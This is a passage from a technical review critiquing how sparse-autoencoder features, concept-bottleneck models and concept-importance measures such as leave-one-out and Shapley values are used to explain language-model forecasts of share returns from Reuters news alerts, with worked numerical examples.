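Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, object that nobody has established what an SAE activation measures. They start from a mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate both a text and its next word. Under certain assumptions, the vector $r$ that a language model computes for a text $t$ is approximately a weighted mixture of log-probabilities:

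$$r \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(z_1 \mid t) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(z_\ell \mid t) \end{pmatrix} + b$$

Here $z_i$ is a concept, $p(z_i \mid t)$ is the probability of each of its possible values given the text $t$, and $A$ and $b$ are constant. If a text is 90% likely to concern monetary policy, the corresponding entry is ln 0.9, or about −0.1. If it is 1% likely, the entry is about −4.6. An entry of zero means that the concept is certainly present, whereas an SAE activation of zero means that the feature is absent. Liu and colleagues therefore drop the SAE's activation function and apply the sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probabilities.

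The method was tested on 27 counterfactual pairs, texts that differ in a single concept. Its automatically extracted features had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with probes trained for each concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAE features. In classifying texts from a few examples, across 113 datasets, the method's advantage over SAEs was not statistically significant.

The theory gives each number a definite meaning, but its assumptions fit financial news poorly. One assumption is that the text almost completely determines which concepts are present, but a news story can easily leave it unclear whether the outlook is good or bad. The result also concerns the vector from which the model directly computes its next-token probabilities, so it does not automatically apply to layer 20. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and the pairs came from a dataset of word analogies,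 which differ greatly from text about monetary policy.

### Models with concepts built in

Madsen and colleagues argue that the weaknesses of probes and SAEs come from adding explanations to a model that was never trained to support them. They trained a new language model, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions through concepts. An automatic annotator first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. In the finished model, a concept module sits between the main network and the output step, and splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

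$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of named concepts and $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for unnamed ones, which the model learns for itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The logit of a token $y$ is then

$$z_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the output step's list of weights for that token.

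This decomposition is exact. The three parts always add up to $h$ because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. The output step only multiplies $h$ by fixed weights, so multiplying each part separately and adding the results gives the same logit. Each named concept's contribution is also exact, because $\hat{k}$ is itself a sum over those concepts. At layer 20 of Gemma, by contrast, 21 nonlinear blocks still separate the SAE's features from the answer.

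Even when the contributions add up exactly to the logit, some of them may have no known meaning. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of the total absolute size of the logit contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 2.9 to a logit, unnamed concepts 0.6 and the residual 0.5, the concept share is 3.5 out of 4.0, or 0.875. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions would leave that share unchanged but make most of the explanation unreadable. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and someone would have to work out what each unnamed concept represents, just as with SAE features.

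Nor is a small residual necessarily harmless. The table shows how it could decide a forecast of an increase (P) or a decrease (N).

| Part | Logit of P | Logit of N | Log-odds of P against N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The residual makes up an eighth of the logit of P but nine-tenths of the log-odds, because the named concepts contribute almost equally to both answers. Removing the residual would raise the concept share to 1 by construction. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it, but this damaged the model's abilities so much that they kept it.

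A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would misunderstand why the effect occurred. And the decomposition covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that a monetary policy concept raised the logit of P, but the concept was active because of computation in earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

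The concept module makes up only about 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The bigger drawback is that the method requires training a new model. Pretraining took about three weeks on 320 processors, after the annotator had labelled more than a trillion tokens, and the resulting concepts explain only Steerling's own predictions. Researchers who want to explain one of Gemma's forecasts still have to find the concepts after training.

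## Naming the features and grouping them into concepts

An SAE identifies its features only by number, so someone has to work out what a feature such as 111712 responds to and name it before it can appear in a chart of concepts. Researchers can work bottom-up, looking for a theme in the texts that activate a feature, or top-down, starting from a concept and looking for features that respond to texts about it. Chen and colleagues worked bottom-up in the February 2026 version of the Brain Scan and top-down in the November 2026 version.

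### Labels written by a language model

In the usual bottom-up procedure, a researcher passes a large body of general text through the model, collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and asks a second language model what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels made this way for many SAEs. Its label for feature 111712 describes expressions of positive sentiment and appreciation.

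Researchers test a label by giving it to a language model with new texts and asking it to predict how strongly each text activates the feature. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, generate each label from 10 documents and test it on 50. The judging model sorts the test documents into bands, from inactive to most active, and the label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands. They keep only features whose labels score above 0.7 and use them in a logistic regression that detects AI-written text, much as the Brain Scan uses features in a regression that predicts returns.

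The filter weakens the detector when the SAE is ready-made, as in the Brain Scan. On one test set, it lowered the detector's AUC, the probability of ranking a random AI-written text above a random human one, from 94.2% to 88.2%, and on three others it lowered AUC by about two points. With SAEs trained further on text from the task, the filter lowered AUC by less than one point on every set. However, Dugan and colleagues report that automatic labels have high recall but low precision, meaning they cover most of the texts that activate a feature but also many that don't. About half of the features in a subset they checked had near-perfect descriptions.

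Some labels fail because the feature responds to a string of letters rather than a meaning. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined Neuronpedia's labels for features in Llama 3.1. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". When they suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another feature, whose label mentions exposure to hazards, activated just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate, but financial text has many similarly ambiguous words. A feature labelled "interest rates" might also activate when a buyer expresses interest in a company, and its contribution to a takeover forecast would then appear under monetary policy.

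Labels can also miss the main thing a feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests labels for features of Gemma 2 models, the family that the Brain Scan uses. For each proposed label, the paper's system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then revises the label based on the results. One feature's label changed from expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting to informal French.

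A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original label was often ranked against four revisions, the maximum. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more convincing, because all four revisions mentioned French and ranked above the original.

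An accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features labelled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although notes on some of them mentioned differences, such as activating in algebra or in scientific writing.

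The usual test cannot detect this problem, because "plural nouns" may correctly predict the activations of all 101 features. McCann proposes testing each label against similar features. A judge uses the label to choose between a text that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will choose correctly only half the time. The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for financial concepts, since nearly all of the most common labels in the sample concern grammar and the features come from two models and many layers. But any method that groups features by their labels will treat features with the same label as identical.

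### Seventeen groups of labels

The February 2026 Brain Scan groups features this way. Chen and colleagues took Neuronpedia's labels for 5,000 features, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, and turned each label into an embedding, so that labels with similar meanings had similar vectors. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This gave 25 clusters, which they merged by hand into 17 named concepts.

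To choose the number of clusters, they used the silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance $a$ to the other points in its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the points in the nearest other cluster:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated. The points here are descriptions of features, so a high score would show that the descriptions fall into distinct groups, but not that they are correct. The grouping does not use the features' activations or decoder directions. Labels such as "reports of rising profits" and "reports of falling profits" would probably have similar embeddings and end up in the same cluster, even if the two features pushed a forecast in opposite directions.

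A concept's name can describe its features poorly, as with "Technical Analysis", which combines clusters 5 and 13. The paper's appendix lists the ten labels nearest the centre of each cluster, and for these two they include "forms", "review", "article" and "evaluation assessment qualities conditions". These labels are about documents and evaluation, not the price patterns that "technical analysis" refers to in finance. The name would be a tolerable summary of them only in the term's broader, everyday sense.

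The February version measures a concept's importance by refitting a predictor of returns without that concept's features and checking how much worse it performs. If it performed worse without these features, that would show that features with labels about documents and evaluation carry information about returns. They might do so because a news alert may report that a rating agency has placed a company's debt under review, or that the company has filed a form with its regulator, and either could move the share price. A high score for "Technical Analysis" would therefore not be evidence that the language model follows price trends, or even that it responds to articles about them.

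The two clusters may also contain features for moving averages and trading ranges, since ten labels are a small sample when the average cluster holds 200 features. If so, the concept would be a mixture, and its score would not show which part mattered. A researcher could check by comparing the features' activations on two sets of alerts, one describing chart patterns and the other describing reviews and filings with no mention of prices.

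The concept "Punctuation and Symbols" merges four clusters (0, 3, 11 and 22) whose labels refer to programming. News alerts contain almost no computer code, so if the features in these clusters are active in the alerts, they must be responding to something else. They may respond to brackets, colons and equals signs, which are common in code. If so, they might well activate most strongly in code, and labels based on their strongest activations would refer to programming. In a news alert, the same features could be responding to a bracket around a ticker symbol, in which case the hand-chosen name would be better than the labels it replaced.

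Even then, the score would need careful interpretation. An alert that compares a company's quarterly earnings with the forecast contains many figures, currency signs and abbreviations, while an alert about a new chief executive may have none. If earnings news moves prices more than other news, features for symbols could help predict returns by identifying earnings reports, and the chart would attribute the effect of information about profits to punctuation.

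Vague labels could be removed before clustering. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a method for generating feature labels, uses a language model to check its training labels. The instructions tell the model to be wary of vague explanations, such as "things", "terms" and "descriptions", and of broad comma-separated lists. They also tell it to reject features whose highlighted words have unrelated meanings, even when the surrounding texts look alike. "Forms" and "article" would be doubtful under the rule about vagueness, and "evaluation assessment qualities conditions" is a broad list, though it has no commas.

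### Forty-six topics chosen in advance

In the November 2026 version, Chen and colleagues chose the concepts first. They picked 46 topics, including Leverage, Inventory, Hedging, Short Selling and Monetary Policy, and grouped them into five themes. They then asked GPT to act as a financial journalist and write short phrases about each topic, ran the phrases through Gemma, and recorded the average activation of each of the 131,072 features for every topic.

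For feature $j$ and topic $k$, call this average $A_{kj}$. The procedure subtracts the feature's average over all $K$ topics, replaces negative results with zero, and converts what is left into shares $\pi_{kj}$ that add up to one. Multiplying a topic's share by the original activation gives its score $s_{kj}$:

$$\tilde{A}_{kj} = \max\Big(0,\; A_{kj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'} A_{k'j}\Big), \qquad \pi_{kj} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{kj}}{\sum_{k'} \tilde{A}_{k'j}}, \qquad s_{kj} = A_{kj}\,\pi_{kj}$$

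Each feature goes to the topic where it scores highest. The share $\pi_{kj}$ is meant to measure how specific the feature is to the topic. The table shows how to calculate this share for three features, with only three topics.

| Activations on topics 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Above-average part | Specificity | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
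| 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |

The features in the top two rows both get full specificity for topic 1 and a score of 4, even though the second feature is three-quarters as active on topic 2 as on topic 1. Its activation of 3 on topic 2 doesn't lower its specificity because the formula counts only above-average activation, and 3 is exactly that feature's average.

The same thing can happen with 46 topics. A feature that responds to financial language in general might have an activation of 4 on phrases about inventory and 3 on phrases about each of the other 45 topics. Its average is about 3.02, so only inventory is above average, and the feature receives full specificity and a score of 4. A feature with an activation of 3.5 on inventory and zero on everything else would score only 3.5, so the formula would rank it below the general feature. Because features count towards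 a topic in proportion to their scores, the general feature would also have more weight in the topic's contribution to a forecast.

Two further cuts reduce the number of features. One uses entropy, which is zero when a feature's specificity falls entirely on one topic and one when it is spread evenly over all of them:

$$H_j = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k} \pi_{kj} \ln \pi_{kj}$$

Chen and colleagues keep features with entropy below 0.6. The third feature in the table, with an entropy of 0.63, would fail only because there are three topics. With 46 topics, a feature split evenly between two has an entropy of 0.18, and one split evenly among nine still passes at 0.57. The general financial feature also passes, with an entropy of zero, because entropy depends on the same shares as specificity.

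The other cut ranks the remaining features within each topic by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for 80% of the topic's total. If a topic had four features with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the procedure would keep the first two. Across all topics, this leaves 7,278 features, an average of 158 per topic. The cut probably removes many features that were split among several topics, since a feature split nine ways scores only a ninth of its activation.

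All the comparison texts are about finance, so the procedure cannot distinguish a financial feature from a non-financial feature that responds to some financial phrases. For example, a feature for cooking ingredients might activate on phrases about wheat, sugar and coffee but not on phrases about the other topics, and so receive full specificity for Commodities. Adding phrases about recipes and sport to the comparison would help remove such features.

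Overlapping topics cause a different problem, because each feature can belong to only one topic. Suppose a feature for central banks has an activation of 4 on Quantitative Easing, 3.9 on Monetary Policy and zero elsewhere. It counts entirely towards Quantitative Easing, but it could have counted towards Monetary Policy if GPT had written a few phrases differently. Such changes in wording would affect the total for the theme that contains both topics less than the ranking of the topics within it.

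The top-down method has three advantages over clustering labels. The names have a definite basis, since a feature is assigned to Leverage only if phrases about leverage activate it. Because the phrases are synthetic, neither the news sample nor the returns influence the labels. Researchers can also choose different topics for different questions.

But the method, like a probe, can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Sentiment is not among the 46 topics, so if an article's tone drives a forecast, the chart will either omit the tone or credit it to whichever topics its features were assigned to. Chen and colleagues used feature 111712 for positive sentiment, citing Neuronpedia's label. They also used a Neuronpedia label to help choose a feature for risk aversion. That label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", is broader than what economists mean by risk aversion,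 which is a preference for a guaranteed payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff.

### Reading the words back

To check the names, Chen and colleagues gave Gemma the same prompt for every topic: "Give me 3 finance/economic concepts without explanation." While the model answered, they steered it with each of the topic's top three features in turn, by adding a large multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. They then made a word cloud of the most frequent words in the answers.

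Steering the model towards Derivatives produced the words "option", "call" and "straddle" (an options trade that profits from a large price move in either direction). Steering towards Governance produced "board", "succession" and "activist", and steering towards Capital Budgeting produced "NPV" (net present value). The paper reports that the words matched the topic in nearly every case.

The word clouds are useful evidence because they depend on how a feature changes the model's output, whereas the names depend on which texts activate it. If a feature assigned to Derivatives responded only to percentage signs, steering with it would be unlikely to produce "straddle".

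The check covers at most 138 of the 7,278 features, or about 2%, and these have the highest scores, so it provides little evidence about the other features in each topic. The steering strength was 200, the largest that still produced coherent text and twice the largest value in the paper's experiments on returns. The word clouds show that a feature can push the model towards a topic, but separate tests are needed to show whether the model relies on that feature at ordinary strength when making a forecast.

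The prompt also hides double meanings. When the model is told to list financial concepts, a feature for the word "exposure", like the one Ronge and colleagues found, would probably produce phrases such as "credit exposure". Its word cloud would look right for Counterparty Risk, even though the feature also responded to photography. Repeating the test with a neutral prompt, such as a request for any three words, would make such features easier to spot. Readers who know the intended topic may also judge a match generously, so it would be better to have people match the clouds to the 46 topics without seeing which topic each cloud was assigned.

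### Looking for chart patterns directly

A genuine technical-analysis concept would have to respond to patterns in prices. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in DINOv2, an image model rather than a language model. They trained it further on price charts so that charts followed by similar returns have similar vectors. Each chart shows 20 trading days of prices, with a moving average and trading volume. To forecast a share's return over the next five days, the method finds the 1,000 most similar past charts and averages the returns that followed them.

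The model represents a chart as 384 numbers, which an SAE rewrites using 16,384 features. In the bottom-up search, the researchers used these features to predict whether returns would be positive and picked the 100 most important. They then examined real charts from the top 5% of each feature's activations and kept the feature only if the charts consistently shared a visible characteristic. This left 30 features, which they grouped into 11 patterns. For example, six features became "Late Breakdown", in which a flat or weakening price ends in a sharp fall.

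The other 70 features also helped predict returns, but they had no consistent visual pattern that the researchers could name. The clustering in the February Brain Scan placed every label in a group and had no step for leaving out features without a consistent pattern, so a feature could end up under a named concept even if the texts that activated it had little in common.

The top-down search began with 11 patterns from earlier research, such as steady upward momentum and a breakout from a trading range. For each pattern, the researchers drew artificial examples, used them to find similar real charts, and kept 50 that they had checked by eye. Features that activated consistently on these charts became candidates. The researchers then looked at the real charts that activated each candidate most strongly, and kept the feature whose charts best reproduced the pattern. For upward momentum, they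 kept feature 6946 because its strongest activations came from charts that rose steadily above a rising moving average.

The reverse check addresses the main weakness of the 46 topics. It would reject a feature that responded to upward momentum but even more strongly to something else. The equivalent for Gemma would be to read the real news articles that most strongly activate each feature assigned to Leverage, and drop the feature if most of those articles were about other subjects. With 7,278 features, a language model would have to do much of the reading.

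Five of the 11 features from the top-down search also passed the bottom-up screen, so the two methods partly agree. To compare the importance of the two sets of features, the researchers moved each new chart's vector away from a feature's decoder direction and searched again for similar past charts. The original portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 6.37. At the strongest setting, this fell to an average of 3.45 for four bottom-up features and 4.72 for the 11 top-down features. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that textbook patterns are present in the model but matter less for its forecasts than the features selected by returns. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the four bottom-up features represented the patterns that had already mattered most to the portfolio, while the top-down average included every pattern on the list.

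## Relative importance measured by refitting a predictor without a concept

In the February 2026 version of the Brain Scan, Chen and colleagues measure the importance of each of their 17 concepts by how much worse a predictor of share returns performs when they refit it without that concept's features.

### From news alerts to a portfolio

The experiment uses Reuters news about American companies from 2015 to 2024, matched to the companies' share returns. The November 2026 version covers 2,108,120 overnight alerts about 6,070 firms over the same years. The alerts average 86 characters, about the length of a headline.

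The language model and its SAE turn each alert into a list of feature activations, and a logistic regression uses the list to predict whether the return will be positive. The February paper describes this return as intraday in one passage and three-day in another, so it is unclear exactly which return the regression predicts.

An SAE has too many features for an ordinary regression, and many of them rise and fall together. If two features always have the same activation, weights of 5 and −4 fit the data exactly as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues deal with this by using principal component analysis, which replaces the features with combinations of them, beginning with the combination that varies most across the alerts. They keep 1,000 combinations and fit the regression to those. If $a$ is the list of activations, $V$ holds the combinations and $\gamma$ holds the regression's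 weights on them, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma \cdot (V^{\top} a) = b + (V\gamma)\cdot a$$

The list $\beta = V\gamma$ therefore contains a weight for each original feature. For the two identical features, the combination is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second, so a regression weight of 1 on the combination gives each feature a weight of 0.71.

Chen and colleagues rank the features by the size of these weights, keep the top 5,000, and sort those into concepts. A weight measures the effect of one unit of activation, however rarely the feature is active. Unless the researchers first put all features on a common scale, a feature with a weight of 0.5 that is active in one alert out of 10,000 will outrank a feature with a weight of 0.1 that is active in half of them. The ranking also favours features that predict returns, so a concept that strongly affects the language model's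 own answers but has no relation to returns could drop out before the researchers compare concepts.

They refit the regression on a rolling basis. Each day, they form a long-short portfolio by ranking companies on the predicted probability of a positive return. The portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio is 5.51 with the 5,000 SAE features and 4.91 with dense embeddings, the language model's ordinary vectors. The regression predicts the sign of the return correctly 51.55% of the time with SAE features and 51.27% with dense embeddings.

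These accuracies are barely better than a constant guess. In the November sample, 48.7% of the intraday returns were positive, so a forecaster who always answered "not positive" would be right 51.3% of the time. The Sharpe ratios are still high because the portfolio trades only at the extremes of the ranking and spreads its money over many shares.

Suppose a strategy holds 100 positions a day, each of which gains 2% with probability 0.515 and otherwise loses 2%. The average gain is 0.06% a day. The standard deviation is about 2% for a single position, but only 0.2% for the average of 100 independent positions. The daily Sharpe ratio is then 0.3, and the annual ratio is about 4.8. Real share prices move together, so to reach that ratio a strategy would need to be right more often than this on the shares it trades.

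SAE features have this advantage over dense embeddings even though an SAE adds no information about the news to the vector it rewrites. The SAE's activation function sets weak signals to zero, which a logistic regression cannot do by itself. With SAE features as inputs, the regression can give weight to a concept only when it is clearly present.

### Seventeen refits

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the formal definition of leave-one-group-out importance. If $L$ is a measure of error, $\hat f$ is the full predictor and $\hat f_{-G}$ is the predictor fitted again without the features in group $G$, then

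$$\text{LOGO}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat f_{-G})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat f)\big]$$

A higher Sharpe ratio is better, so Chen and colleagues reverse the order and subtract the ratio without the concept from the full portfolio's ratio.

Refitting the predictor without a concept shows how much of the concept's information the other 16 concepts cannot supply, because the new fit can adjust their weights to make up for its absence. Keeping the old weights and setting the concept's activations to zero would instead show how much that particular regression relied on the concept.

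The February paper also reports how well each concept predicts returns alone. The table gives both measures for five of the 17 concepts.

| Concept | Sharpe ratio lost without it | Sharpe ratio using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 3.81 |
| Finance/Markets | 0.42 | 4.89 |
| Technical Analysis | 0.41 | 4.82 |
| Temporal Concepts | 0.41 | 1.27 |
| Punctuation and Symbols | 0.07 | 4.65 |

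A concept called Risks also has a loss of 0.41. Chen and colleagues interpret Temporal Concepts, whose features respond to dates and times, as a complement to the other concepts because it has little predictive power alone but is useful alongside them. They interpret Punctuation and Symbols as redundant because it predicts returns well alone but mostly repeats information available elsewhere.

The interpretation of punctuation follows directly from the numbers. The case for dates and times is less obvious, because Temporal Concepts also contributes less in company (0.41) than alone (1.27). But Sharpe ratios do not add up like sums of money. When two strategies have uncorrelated returns, the best mixture of them has a ratio equal to the square root of the sum of their squared ratios. Without Temporal Concepts the portfolio has a ratio of 5.10, and adding an uncorrelated strategy with a ratio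 of 1.27 would raise it to

$$\sqrt{5.10^2 + 1.27^2} \approx 5.26$$

That is a gain of 0.16. The reported gain of 0.41 is more than twice as large, which supports the idea that dates and times improve the use of other concepts.

They cannot do so by changing what the other concepts mean, because a logistic regression only adds up separate contributions. It cannot, for example, give good news more weight when it is recent. But it can use one feature to cancel the noise in another. Suppose that words of praise appear both in real good news and in routine conference announcements, which do not move prices, and that only the routine announcements contain a date. A positive weight on praise and a negative weight on dates would then isolate the real news, even though dates alone predict nothing.

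The February paper concludes that news embeddings work "largely because the model captures fine-grained sentiment". The table offers limited support for this. Without the Sentiment features, the portfolio still has a ratio of 4.97, or 90% of the ratio with all features. Finance/Markets, Technical Analysis, and Punctuation and Symbols each predict returns better alone than Sentiment does. Those groups may also contain features that respond to tone, since their names describe their contents only roughly. If so, tone could matter as much as the paper concludes, but the Sentiment score would not measure it.

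The order of the top concepts is also uncertain. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* recommends estimating such losses by resampling, which means repeating the comparison on different divisions of the data. The figures above come from a single trading history. A formula that Jobson and Korkie published in 1981 and Memmel corrected in 2003 gives a rough idea of their precision. For two portfolios with Sharpe ratios near 5, a correlation of 0.95 and eight years of daily returns, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12. On these assumptions, the loss of 0.54 for Sentiment is too large to be chance, but the loss of 0.07 for punctuation could be. Sentiment leads Finance/Markets by one standard error, which could easily be chance. Even a loss clearly above zero should be compared with the losses from removing random groups of the same size before it is attributed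 to the concept's meaning.

### Why the "Shapley Sharpe" is not a Shapley value

The February paper calls the loss from leaving out a concept its "Shapley Sharpe". The name refers to a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Applied to concepts, the rule adds them to the predictor one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each concept with the average improvement at the moment it joins. If $v(S)$ is the Sharpe ratio from a set of concepts $S$, and there are $n$ concepts in total, the Shapley value of concept $g$ is

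$$\phi_g = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, g} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{g\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The sum covers every set that does not contain $g$. The leave-one-out loss is the term in which $g$ joins after all the other concepts, and the concept's performance alone is the term in which $g$ joins first. Each of these terms has a weight of $1/n$. With 17 concepts, each Shapley value is a weighted average of 65,536 improvements. The February paper measures two of these for each concept, which together have 2/17 of the weight, or about 12%.

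Two small examples show how much the loss can differ from the Shapley value. In the first, two concepts are duplicates, and the Sharpe ratio is 4 with either one or both. In the second, a concept for the direction of the news gives a Sharpe ratio of 3 alone, a concept for its timing gives 0, and the two together give 4.

| Concept | Alone | Lost without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
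| Duplicate B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Direction | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Timing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each of two duplicate concepts adds 4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Leaving out one duplicate and refitting loses nothing, because the other carries the same information. Judged by these losses alone, neither concept would seem to matter, although removing both would lose the full 4. Direction adds 3 if it joins first and 4 if it joins after timing, so its Shapley value is 3.5. Timing adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins after direction, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

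If a predictor with no concepts has a Sharpe ratio of zero, Shapley values sum to the full predictor's Sharpe ratio, which is 4 in both cases here. The losses sum to 0 for the duplicates and to 5 for direction and timing. In the February paper, the 17 losses sum to 4.83 while the full portfolio's ratio is 5.51, so the losses are not shares of the portfolio's performance, and it would be wrong to say that "sentiment accounts for 10% of the Sharpe ratio". Even if the losses summed to 5.51, they would not be shares, because duplicates lower the sum, complementary concepts raise it, and the two effects can cancel.

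Computing time is the likely reason for the shortcut. Leave-one-out needs 18 predictors, one with every concept and 17 that each omit one concept. Exact Shapley values need a predictor for each of the $2^{17}$, or 131,072, combinations of concepts, including the empty one. If fitting a predictor and simulating its trades took one minute, the leave-one-out losses would take 18 minutes and the Shapley values about 91 days. Approximating the Shapley values with 200 random orderings of the concepts, at no more than 17 fits each, would take under two and a half days.

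### Sharing credit among correlated concepts

Researchers in finance and economics have also used Shapley values to measure forecasting performance. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) introduced a version that divides a trained model's out-of-sample error among its predictors, in parts that sum exactly to the total. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to measures of portfolio performance, and its method can assign contributions to groups of predictors as well as to single ones. A researcher could treat each of the 17 concepts as such a group.

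Some statisticians doubt that Shapley values are worth the trouble. *Feature Importance* (2023), a review of the subject, concludes that they are much more complicated and expensive than leave-one-out measures but "have little to offer beyond" them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) explains the difficulty with an extreme case. Suppose that $d$ features are perfect copies of one another, and that any one of them explains an amount $\beta^2$ of the variation in the outcome. The Shapley value of each copy is

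$$s = \frac{\beta^2}{d}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and 17 copies, each copy's importance is 4/17, or about 0.24. A leave-one-out measure gives each copy zero. With many copies, both measures make each one look unimportant, even though any one would be enough for the forecast. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* argues that a single copy's importance cannot be determined from the data, and that a good method should therefore give an infinitely wide margin of error.

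The same paper objects that a Shapley value depends on predictors nobody intends to use. A fund with all 17 concepts available has little reason to care how much dates and times would improve a forecast based only on healthcare and law. The fund would care if it wanted to pay the suppliers of 17 data sets according to their contributions, because under leave-one-out the suppliers of two identical data sets would receive nothing.

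Shapley values and leave-one-out scores both depend on how researchers divide features into concepts. In the earlier example, duplicates A and B each had a Shapley value of 2. If a clustering algorithm splits A into two groups that each still contain all of A's information, three interchangeable groups share the total of 4, and each gets 1.33. A's two groups together now get 2.67, and B's value falls to 1.33, even though the language model, the news and the returns haven't changed. Under leave-one-out, splitting an important concept can reduce its score to zero. If Chen and colleagues had divided Sentiment into two groups with similar information, each might have scored close to zero.

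Removing correlated concepts together would test for overlap with little extra computation. Finance/Markets and Technical Analysis each predict returns well alone, and the losses from removing each one separately sum to 0.83. If removing both produced a loss much larger than 0.83, each must have partly replaced the other when only one was removed. Testing every pair of the 17 concepts would take 136 more refits. There is reason to expect overlap, since the correlations among the forecasts from different concepts range from 0.12 to 0.84 in the February paper.

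### Other topics, another ranking

The November 2026 version repeats the return-prediction experiment with the 7,278 features assigned to its 46 topics. It now ranks individual features by the average size of their regression weights over the annual estimation windows, instead of computing leave-one-group-out importance.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in the full predictor | 5,000 | 7,278 |
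| Sharpe ratio, SAE features | 5.51 | 5.22 |
| Sharpe ratio, dense embeddings | 4.91 | 3.67 |
| Concepts | 17 groups of labels | 46 topics chosen in advance |
| Measure of importance | Loss after refitting | Size of regression weights |

The benchmark with dense embeddings fell by 1.24 between the versions, so something besides the list of features must also have changed, and comparisons are safe only within a version. In both versions, the SAE features do at least as well as dense embeddings, which is good evidence that a researcher can use named inputs without losing performance. In the November version, even the 50 most predictive features give a ratio of 3.84, slightly above the dense benchmark. Some of the performance in either version may come from outcomes that the language model memorised in training.

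The ten features with the largest weights in November belong to seven topics. Financial Distress and Revenues Growth come from corporate finance, Commodities, Derivatives and Fixed Income from financial markets, and Unemployment and Gross Domestic Product (GDP) from macroeconomics. None comes from portfolio management or risk management. Lower-ranked features also cover topics such as Governance, Mergers & Acquisitions and Monetary Policy.

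Financial distress and revenue growth are obvious reasons for a share price to move. Unemployment and GDP are more surprising, because the alerts are 86 characters long and about individual companies. The feature assigned to Unemployment may respond to company layoffs, and the one assigned to GDP may respond to quarterly percentage changes, which are as common in earnings reports as in national statistics. If so, the regression would be using relevant information, but the features' names would be misleading.

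Sentiment leads the February table, but it and technical analysis are both absent from the November list. Their absence is no evidence that either stopped mattering, because Chen and colleagues changed the list of concepts and neither is among the 46 topics used in November. A feature that responds to gloomy language about companies could belong to Sentiment in February and to Financial Distress in November, with the same activations and the same relation to returns.

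The change of measure also makes the rankings hard to compare. A topic with a single large weight can reach the top ten, while a topic with 200 moderate weights may matter more in total but never appear there. A large weight also does not imply a large loss after refitting, since two duplicate features can both have large weights even though either could be removed without making the refitted predictor worse.

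### Predicting earnings surprises

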